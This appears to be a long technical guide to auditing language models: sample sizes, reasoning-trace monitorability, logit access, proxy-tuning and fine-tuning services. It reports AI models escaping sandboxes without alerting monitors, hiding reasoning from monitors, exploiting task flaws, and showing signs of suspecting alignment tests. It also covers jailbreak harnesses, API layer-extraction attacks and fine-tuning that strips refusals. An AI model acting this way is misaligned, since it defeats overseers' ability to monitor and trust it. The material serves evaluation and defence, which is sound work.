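An auditor who can collect only 3,000 replies should therefore use 3,000 different prompts, unless the aim is to measure how much replies to one prompt vary. Variants of a single template do not really count as different prompts. Grading errors further raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures show only that the rate is below 0.125%.

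The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. Results from short, polite questions in English are weak evidence about long conversations or other languages, and no evidence about someone who is trying to cause a failure. OpenAI's playbook describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. They found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, and had a coding agent build a harness that kept applying it after each block. A random sample of ordinary use would contain no such attack. A model with evaluation awareness may also behave better on prompts that look like tests than in real use.

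In tests of dangerous abilities, a model may fail only because the tester stopped too early. When AISI raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound.

Evaluators also need to check a model's successes, because the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model exploited flaws in the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on the time the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had obtained some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

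### Versions without filters or refusals

A test of ability can also fail because the model refuses or a filter intervenes. A developer can remove the filters by switching off its classifiers, but the model's trained refusals remain. For AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach and do. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs even though its safeguards were off.

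In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An auditor who counted refusals as failed escapes would have reported about 16%, assuming the refusal rate was the same in every sandbox. The lower figure measures how this version behaves when asked to escape, and the higher one is closer to what it could do if it stopped refusing.

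A helpful-only model removes most of this ambiguity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts used one to test their own scenarios from start to finish for the assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These scores are expert judgements, which are weaker evidence than a trial with novices. But the experts could judge guidance that the released model's refusals would have hidden.

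OpenAI let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology compare versions of a model with and without safeguards. A low score on both versions suggests that the model lacks the ability being tested. If only the version with safeguards scores low, safety depends on the safeguards, and an auditor should concentrate on attacking them.

### What the reasoning trace adds

A developer's summary of the reasoning trace may include the model's plan but omit the one sentence where the model guesses it is being tested, so auditors looking for deception need the raw trace.

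An evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, shows what reasoning traces can add to final answers. It put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third, so it did not appear to be sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples from this situation, the raw traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, against 0% in comparison runs. These signs make the high scores much less reassuring, although they don't show that GPT-5.5 would have sandbagged if it had suspected nothing. An auditor with only the final answers could not have seen them.

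A trace can be useful without recording everything the model computes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication in which the model does not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader who knows this can still follow the work. The paper therefore studies monitorability, which *Monitoring Monitorability* defines as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

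Auditors can measure one form of monitorability by changing the prompt and checking whether the trace reveals the effect. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 10% of its replies, and hinting at that answer in the prompt raises the rate to 60%. If the traces hardly ever mention the hint, they are poor evidence of what influenced the model. This test needs only prompts and raw traces.

### How far to trust a clean trace

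As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that reading traces caught misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Newer models depend less on writing their reasoning down and can more easily control what it contains.

AISI measured the first change with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model. The exact figure is uncertain, since AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes for Astra and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, puts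 the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Most of that range is still well above 6 minutes.

Models have also become better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's published safety documentation, reports that for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. AISI found that models still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide their reasoning unprompted.

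When OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, the model shortened its reasoning disproportionately on harmful tasks and occasionally evaded monitors that saw only the trace. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

A clean trace is more reassuring when the misbehaviour requires more written reasoning. Deliberately getting a question wrong requires very little, but for harder tasks the trace remains informative. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on something else. It solved such problems, but a monitor that saw its trace and actions, and was told to look for unrelated mathematics, caught it every time.

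OpenAI infers from this that the risk is largely limited to misbehaviour that a model can carry out without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down useful facts without revealing what they are for, much as someone planning a crime could copy out a train timetable. The objection seems right for plans whose individual steps look innocent. The mathematics test doesn't resolve it, because the monitor in that test knew what kind of content to look for.

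An auditor can partly allow for this by first measuring what the model can do without written reasoning on similar but harmless tasks. If the dangerous task is much harder than what the model can do this way, a clean trace is some evidence that the model did not attempt it. If the task is easier, the auditor should give the trace little weight and examine the model's actions. Actions are not always enough either. In AISI's sandbox test, the monitor saw only actions and missed 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox, though it caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

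How developers build and train a model affects how much its reasoning trace reveals. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models solve more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Training with rewards and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Outsiders with text access can't examine how a model was built or trained. Redwood Research (2026) therefore wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow reasoning that never appears as text.

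### Comparing snapshots from training

Developers sometimes give auditors a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model taken before training is finished. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. This lets auditors get results before release, but later training can change the model, so they need to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version.

A series of checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces over the run, while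 signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, it took about 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is a likely cause. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

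Comparing snapshots can also produce false trends. OpenAI tested snapshots from a long training run for sandbagging, and the traces seemed to become less informative late in the run. For each question, researchers had compared 30 replies under a condition meant to induce sandbagging with 30 replies without it, and kept the question if the first group did worse. Guan and colleagues later found that the late snapshots were often not sandbagging. Many of the kept questions showed a difference only by chance, so there was no sandbagging to find in the traces.

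They corrected this by using 60% of the replies to choose questions with a clear effect and the other 40% to measure monitorability. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, too few to report a result. An auditor who compares snapshots should likewise use separate replies to choose questions and to measure effects.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model for traces that carry information about its eventual output. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool one. They tried it on three test models whose traces had been deliberately made less informative by earlier training, in one case by training the model against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, but a model like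 Astra, which can do more without writing anything down, may respond less well.

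## Using token probabilities to measure and steer a model

A model computes an exact probability for every token it might write next. An auditor who can only read replies has to estimate these probabilities by counting how often each output appears. Some services reveal part of the probabilities, which removes much of the counting, and some also let customers change them.

### Logits, log-probabilities and bias

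If z(w) is the logit of token w and b(w) is a number that the customer adds to it, the softmax formula becomes:

p(w) = exp(z(w) + b(w)) / sum of exp(z(v) + b(v)) over all tokens v

The full logits are the z values for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial service that returned them (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Services that reveal probabilities usually return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, up to 20 in one OpenAI interface, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. For any other token, the customer learns only an upper limit on its probability. If the twentieth most likely token has a probability of 0.002, no unlisted token can have a higher one.

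Adding a logit bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(b). A bias of 1 makes the odds 2.7 times as high, a bias of 5 makes them 148 times as high, and a bias of −100 bans the token in practice. Customers can use a bias without seeing any probabilities, so a service can offer either feature without the other.

### Measuring without counting

Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" with a probability of 0.001. An auditor who can only sample replies needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures. If the service lists the log-probability of "Sure", the auditor needs only one request to read the value, −6.91, and convert it to the probability. If "Sure" isn't listed, adding a bias of 5 raises its probability to 0.129, which may put it on the list. The auditor can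 then divide the new odds by 148 (e^5) to recover the original odds, provided the service calculates log-probabilities after adding the bias.

However, the first token doesn't determine what the model will do. A reply that starts with "Sure" may still turn into a refusal, and one that starts with "First" may comply. The probability that the model complies is the sum of the probabilities of all compliant replies, which nobody can list. An auditor could score a few typical ones by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, but only if the service provides these for text the auditor supplies. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI once allowed this through a combination of two settings, which it blocked in 2023. First-token probabilities are therefore most useful when that token is the whole answer, as in multiple-choice tests and yes-or-no judgements.

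On a multiple-choice test, they remove the luck of the draw. Take 100 questions and a model that gives the right letter with a probability of 0.7 on each. If the software draws one answer per question, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is:

sqrt(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model gives the right letter a 70% probability on each. If the auditor samples one answer per question, the score has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be chance. Averaging the probabilities of the right letters instead gives 70% every time. To reduce the standard deviation to one point by sampling, the auditor would need 21 answers to each question, or 2,100 in total. Reading the probabilities doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 100 questions were chosen. Only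 using more questions does.

A deployer that uses a language model as an output classifier can ask it whether a reply is harmful and calculate a score:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

With log-probabilities of −2.3 for "yes" and −0.11 for "no", the score is 0.10. If the deployer saw only the answer "no", it could not tell this reply from one with a score of 0.001. With the scores, it can set a threshold of 0.05 and block the first reply but not the second. If the scores are calibrated, about 10% of the replies that score near 0.10 are harmful. A deployer has to check this on labelled replies, because a model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Google suggested classification by confidence as one use of log-probabilities in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, when it introduced them for its Gemini models in July 2025.

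Log-probabilities also make it easier to notice that a developer has changed a model. If a token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.64, an auditor who estimates it by counting replies needs roughly 4,000 replies from before the change and 4,000 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With log-probabilities, a few readings before and after may be enough. The auditor first has to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed, since a service may compute slightly different numbers each time. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" so that customers can notice changes in its systems, but the company assigns this label itself, so it is little help in checking the company's account.

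### Banning tokens and enforcing a format

The simplest way to steer a model through its logits is to ban tokens. The advisory firm whose assistant promoted a fraudulent product could try to ban the product's name. But the name probably consists of several tokens, and harmless words may share them. The model could also spell the name with different tokens or describe the product without naming it. Long lists of bans are also impractical because OpenAI limits each request to 300 adjusted tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues. Bans work better when only a few answers are permitted, such as "yes" and "no".

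Constrained decoding updates the bans at every step. Software tracks the required format and, before each token is chosen, excludes all tokens that would break it. If the firm's format allows three approved products, only tokens that continue one of those three names remain possible at that point. OpenAI offers this as Structured Outputs, where the customer supplies a schema describing the fields and their permitted values. In strict mode the output always follows the schema. OpenAI also accepts grammars that constrain what the model sends to a customer's own tools.

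Forcing a model's output to fit a schema doesn't make the content sensible. Suppose the model has a 90% probability of declining to recommend anything, a 6% probability of choosing product A and a 4% probability of choosing product B. If the schema doesn't allow it to decline, the probabilities become 60% for A and 40% for B, and the client receives a recommendation to which the model originally gave a low probability. The firm should therefore include an option such as "none of these" in the schema and send cases where the model chooses it to a human adviser.

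### Proxy-tuning

Bans and schemas only work for rules that someone can write down in advance. To change a model's general manner, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take the adjustments from a pair of small models. One has had further training toward the desired behaviour, and the other is the same model without that training. The difference between their logits shows which tokens the training favoured, and proxy-tuning adds this difference to the logits of a large model:

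new logit(w) = large(w) + α × (small tuned(w) − small untuned(w))

The number α sets the strength, and is 1 in the main experiments. For example, if the large model gives token A a logit of 2.0 and token B a logit of 1.0, A has a probability of 73%. If the difference between the small models is −1.5 for A and +1.0 for B, the new logits are 0.5 and 2.0, and A's probability falls to 18%. With α at 0.5, it would be 44%. The software draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text for all three models, and repeats the calculation. Steering through activations, by contrast, changes the model's computation before the model produces any logits.

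Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They used the 7B chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 70B model, then compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Chat 7B alone | Proxy-tuned 70B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
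| Arithmetic word problems solved | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model, and 91% for the 13B model. Results varied widely between tests. Proxy-tuning eliminated toxic replies, but on arithmetic the 70B model gained only about half as much as it did from direct tuning. Proxy-tuning therefore looks more promising for changing a model's behavior than for drawing out its full ability. The toxicity result is less impressive because the 7B chat model produced no toxic replies by itself. The large model improved performance on other tests.

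Proxy-tuning transferred specialised training less well. A 13B model proxy-tuned with a 7B code model scored 65.7% and 42.8% on two programming tests, while the 7B code model alone scored 68.9% and 53.6%. The proxy-tuned 70B model beat the 7B code model on only one test. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger general model adds little once the small one has been trained for the domain. A deployer should therefore test the small model alone before paying to run all three models.

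On the misleading questions, raising the strength α from 0.2 to 2.0 made the answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because the model declined to answer too often at higher values. A deployer can choose α for each product without retraining anything.

The models need a shared vocabulary because the formula adds their scores for each token. If one model has a token for "computation" and another splits the word into "com", "put" and "ation", their scores can't be added token by token. OpenAI publishes the software that splits text for its closed models, so someone could build a small model with a matching vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the problem by having the models predict bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. A version of Llama 3.1 steered this way consistently outperformed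 both its untuned version and the small tuned model. The method still needs the large model's predictions.

Proxy-tuning loses most of its effectiveness when only the top few values are visible. A customer can't calculate the new probability of a token whose original score is hidden, and the useful tokens are often ones to which the untuned model gives a low probability. In one experiment with Llama 2, the small model had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer. The proxy-tuned models did so in over 99.7% of replies, although their large models had not been tuned on this format.

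Liu and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5, which returned five log-probabilities. They had to use multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered. They could not generate longer answers because the service always started a new reply and could not continue a partial one. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a modest gain for a favourable test, since they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions.

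In principle, a customer could steer the large model without seeing its scores, by calculating the difference between the small models' scores on its own machines and sending the largest values as logit biases. But the biases stay fixed for a whole request, while the difference changes with each token. The customer would have to request one token at a time and have the service continue from the text so far, which the GPT-3.5 interface did not allow.

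An attacker could use the same method to weaken the large model's refusals, by tuning the small model to comply with harmful requests and applying the resulting difference in logits to the large model. A developer that allows detailed control over logits therefore has to keep filtering the finished text.

### Why developers withhold these numbers

A second reason for developers to restrict logits is that anyone who collects enough of them can work out the length of x, the list of activations that the final layer turns into logits. If x contained only two numbers, every list of 100,000 logits would be a mixture of the same two patterns, so the logits for any third prompt could be written as a combination of the logits for two different prompts. With h numbers in x, this takes the logits for h prompts. Carlini and colleagues collected logits from Pythia-1.4B, an open model, and found that new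 prompts stopped adding independent patterns after 2,048, which is the length of its x, also called its hidden width.

The same data yield U, the matrix that turns x into logits, apart from an unknown mixing of its rows. To get from five log-probabilities to full logits, the attacker adds a large bias B to a few tokens so that they appear on the list next to the most likely token, R. For each token i with returned log-probability y(i):

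z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

With B = 10, y(i) = −0.30 and y(R) = −1.35, the difference is −0.30 + 1.35 − 10 = −8.95, so token i was originally about 7,700 times less likely than R. Each request reveals this difference for four tokens, and the attacker sends more requests until the list is complete.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden widths of the older models ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) for $1 and $2. Extracting their final layers cost $4 and $12. The team also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

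The attack does little direct damage. It exposes only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to others or any immediate practical use for what it reveals. But a model's width often tracks its total size, which companies keep secret from competitors. It is unclear whether the attack is more of a threat than distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another's outputs. Log-probabilities help with distillation too, because they include information about likely tokens that the original model did not output.

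OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The possible defences all take something away from honest users:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it in the forms tested | Token bans, custom constraints and proxy-tuning through biases |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | Finer adjustments |
| Allow either bias or log-probabilities in a request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Readings of tokens outside the top few |
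| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | Precision |

Withholding log-probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still set biases. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the bias needed reveals the gap between that token's logit and the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

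None of this is a strong reason to withhold token probabilities from auditors, who can sign contracts and work under supervision. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build separate research interfaces that show logits to sufficiently trusted researchers. Developers could do this without changing the public interface.

### What the main services return

OpenAI and Google offer less access to token probabilities on their newer models than they did on older ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and customers can't turn reasoning off on two of the models it covers. The table shows what the companies offered in autumn 2026, according to their documentation, and includes one company that hosts models for customers.

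| Service and models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None, as reasoning is always on | In the general reference, but support varies by model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 per token with reasoning off, none with it on | In the general reference, but support varies by model |
| Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*: Gemini | Not among the listed settings | Not among the listed settings |
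| Weights & Biases: hosted models | Yes | Yes |

Customers should test logit bias before relying on it, since Microsoft listed it in 2025 as unsupported on the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts. Support for log-probabilities can be unreliable too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability with reasoning off but returned an error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from its mini version. Structured Outputs remains available across the GPT-6 models, probably because it gives customers control over the output without showing them token probabilities.

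Google's change was more abrupt. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, an older version of the page in the table, offered the log-probabilities of up to five tokens. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer whose classifier used five log-probabilities from Gemini 3 and 3.1 reports that requests suddenly began returning an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision. Someone who appears to work for Google replied that the service was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason. A deployer that loses log-probabilities this way has to sample several verdicts per reply, ask the model to state a score in words, or move its classifier to a model that still returns them.

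### The limit set by reasoning

Even if developers returned every log-probability, the numbers would say less about a model that reasons before it answers. The model computes the probability of an answer after it has written a particular reasoning trace, and another trace might lead elsewhere. The overall probability is an average over all possible traces r:

P(answer) = sum of P(r) × P(answer given r) over all traces r

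Suppose that answer A has a probability of 0.99 after 30% of a model's traces and 0.02 after the other 70%. The overall probability of A is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31. A single reading would be either 0.99 or 0.02, both far from how often the model answers A, so the auditor has to sample many traces and average the readings. In this example, averaging the readings from 100 traces is about as precise as counting the answers from 108, so using log-probabilities barely reduces the number of traces needed.

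Turning reasoning off restores the exact figure, but only for the model running without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra may refuse a request with reasoning on and accept the same request with it off, or the reverse. An auditor can report the figure as a result for customers who run the model without reasoning, but it doesn't replace tests of the mode that other customers use.

The answer is also harder to steer once a trace has settled it. The adjustment that cut token A from 73% to 18% in the example above would cut it only from 99% to 89%. Someone who wants to change a reasoning model's conclusions therefore has to influence the reasoning itself. Proxy-tuning could do this only if the service exposed the trace's logits too.

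## Changing behaviour through a developer's fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce a model's reasoning as well as its answer, so it can alter conclusions that the model forms too early for logit adjustments to affect. The customer usually supplies only the training material, and the developer changes the weights.

### What the customer sends

Google Cloud offers three kinds of tuning for its Gemini models. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer sends hundreds or thousands of prompts, each with the reply the model should give. The service then lowers this loss:

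loss = −(sum of log p(token) over all tokens in the target reply)

Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. This suits qualities such as tone, which people can recognise more easily than define. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends first doing supervised tuning on the better replies, then using the pairs to widen the gap in probability. One common formula comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023):

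loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (gain of better reply − gain of worse reply))))

A reply's gain is the rise in its log-probability since training began, and β is a constant that the trainer sets. Both gains start at 0, so the loss starts at 0.69. If the better reply's gain is 2 and the worse one's is −1, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.55.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer sends prompts and a rule for scoring replies. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the rule scores them from −1 to 1, and the service makes high-scoring replies more likely. A few dozen prompts can be enough. The score can come from a comparison with a known answer, another model's judgement, or the customer's own code. Google's reinforcement tuning includes the reasoning trace in training, which its supervised tuning does not.

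Suppose the advisory firm from earlier sections scores a response −1 if it recommends an unapproved product and 0 otherwise. A model that never recommends anything would get the highest possible score, so the firm also has to reward useful advice about approved products.

### Small added matrices

Many services leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA adds a second path through two thin matrices, A and B:

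output = x · W + s × (x · A) · B

The constant s sets the strength of the addition. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

A developer can keep one copy of the large model and attach a different adapter for each customer. Removing the adapter restores the original model. *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' product page for its fine-tuning service, states that training a LoRA adapter can match full fine-tuning with the right set-up. A small adapter can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

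### Uploading a file or running the training

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer supplies a data file and can set the number of passes through the data, the adapter size and a multiplier for the step size, while Google's software does the rest.

Tinker splits training into separate commands, which the customer's program can call in any order. One generates replies, another computes gradients, a third updates the adapter and a fourth saves it. The customer can also supply its own loss function and download the saved adapter. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service in which the customer writes the training loop.

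This control helps with safety because a customer can penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour on prompts unrelated to the job. It also makes supervision harder. A developer that receives a complete data file can inspect it before training, but one that runs separate commands receives the data in batches. It also can't filter the replies of a model that the customer runs elsewhere.

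### Safety uses

**Refusals and a house policy.** Fine-tuning can train a model to follow a policy with less reliance on the system prompt. The advisory firm could write examples in which the assistant follows its existing rules, such as passing tax questions to a human adviser. For each rule, it also needs examples of similar questions the assistant should answer, such as a general question about how taxes affect savings. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions tax.

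Training can also improve safety properties other than refusals. Thinking Machines reports a Stanford experiment in which researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for reasoning that helped another model predict how gpt-oss-20b's answers would change with the prompt. Monitoring accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 new questions. The result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

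**Fine-tuning can narrow a model to one job.** The investment firm Bridgewater trained an open-weight Qwen model to pick out relevant financial information. It reached 84.7% accuracy on six tasks, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, at about a fourteenth of the cost. A deployer can tightly restrict such a model because it needs only a few tools and permitted outputs.

Training a model for one job does not reliably remove its other abilities, though, and may weaken useful ones. When MIT researchers taught a small Qwen model to use tools, ordinary supervised tuning raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 63.2% but cut its average score on six tests of earlier skills from 65.5% to 56.0%. A method that also trained the model on its own replies reached 70.6% accuracy and kept the earlier skills at 65.4%. Neither result shows that a model trained for one job has lost a dangerous ability, so the deployer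 still needs filters and permissions.

**Mixing in safety examples.** Training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. Adding some refusals to the training data is an easy precaution. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that models became substantially safer, with little loss of general ability, when about 3% of the training examples were safety demonstrations (150 in a dataset of 5,000). Adding too many safety demonstrations made the models refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

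**Drawing out abilities for an audit.** Prompting may not get the best performance out of a model. Mercor, a company that builds training tasks, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1,240 tasks from banking, law and consulting. The model then fully solved 110 of 480 new tasks, up from 55. An auditor who tested only the original model would have measured half the success rate it reached after a short training run. Fine-tuning can also undo some sandbagging.

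Some of the gain in score after fine-tuning may come from new learning. How much this matters depends on the threat. If an attacker could do the same training, the higher score is the relevant one, whatever its source. If the auditor wants to find hidden abilities in the released model, training on a few examples that show the expected format and effort gives better evidence than training on a thousand that teach the subject.

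A public fine-tuning service is poorly suited to this kind of audit, because the developer's checks may reject the dangerous material the audit needs. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with fine-tuning access could learn about harmful abilities and ways around safeguards, and that this information would help an attacker if it leaked. They suggest precautions such as temporary accounts and records of who did what.

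### A procedure with tests before and after

A deployer can find most of the problems described below by testing the same things before and after training.

1. Write the tests before collecting training data. They should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, both sides of each rule in the house policy, the job itself, general skills, and open questions that have nothing to do with the job.
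2. Run them on the original model, with the version pinned and the system prompt and sampling settings recorded.
3. Check the training examples for bad advice, faulty code and other behaviour the model shouldn't copy. Add safety examples, and keep any test prompts out.
4. Train with the service's default settings and save several checkpoints.
5. Repeat every test on each checkpoint, with the deployer's own filters off and then on. Choose the checkpoint that does the job well enough without failing the safety tests, even if a later one does the job better.
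6. Release the model to a few users first, and repeat the procedure whenever the base model changes.

Tests with more prompts can detect smaller changes. Suppose the original model complies with 3 of 300 harmful requests and the tuned one with 15. The difference is four percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance, and the deployer would need more prompts to find out.

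### Losing refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and replies, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. After training on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose from about 5% to over 30%, and the Llama model's rose from under 1% to about 16%. Larger training steps generally raised the rate more. Adding safety examples lowered the rate, but not to its original level.

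A later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), suggests why refusals are so fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, but fine-tuning can easily change that start. They tried a loss that keeps the probabilities of the first tokens close to the original model's. After training on harmful examples with this loss, a Llama 2 model complied with about 5% of harmful requests, compared with nearly 90% after ordinary training. Customers can use this method only if the service accepts a custom loss.

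Customers of a data-file service have the simpler option of leaving safety instructions out of the training prompts and adding them when the model is in use. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that models kept more of their refusals this way. This conflicts with Google's general advice to make training prompts resemble those in production, so a deployer should test both versions. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to how many refusals a current Gemini model would lose.

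### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour in areas the training data didn't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

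The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked partly for the striking answers they produced. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open-weight Qwen model trained on the same code had a rate of about 5% on the eight questions.

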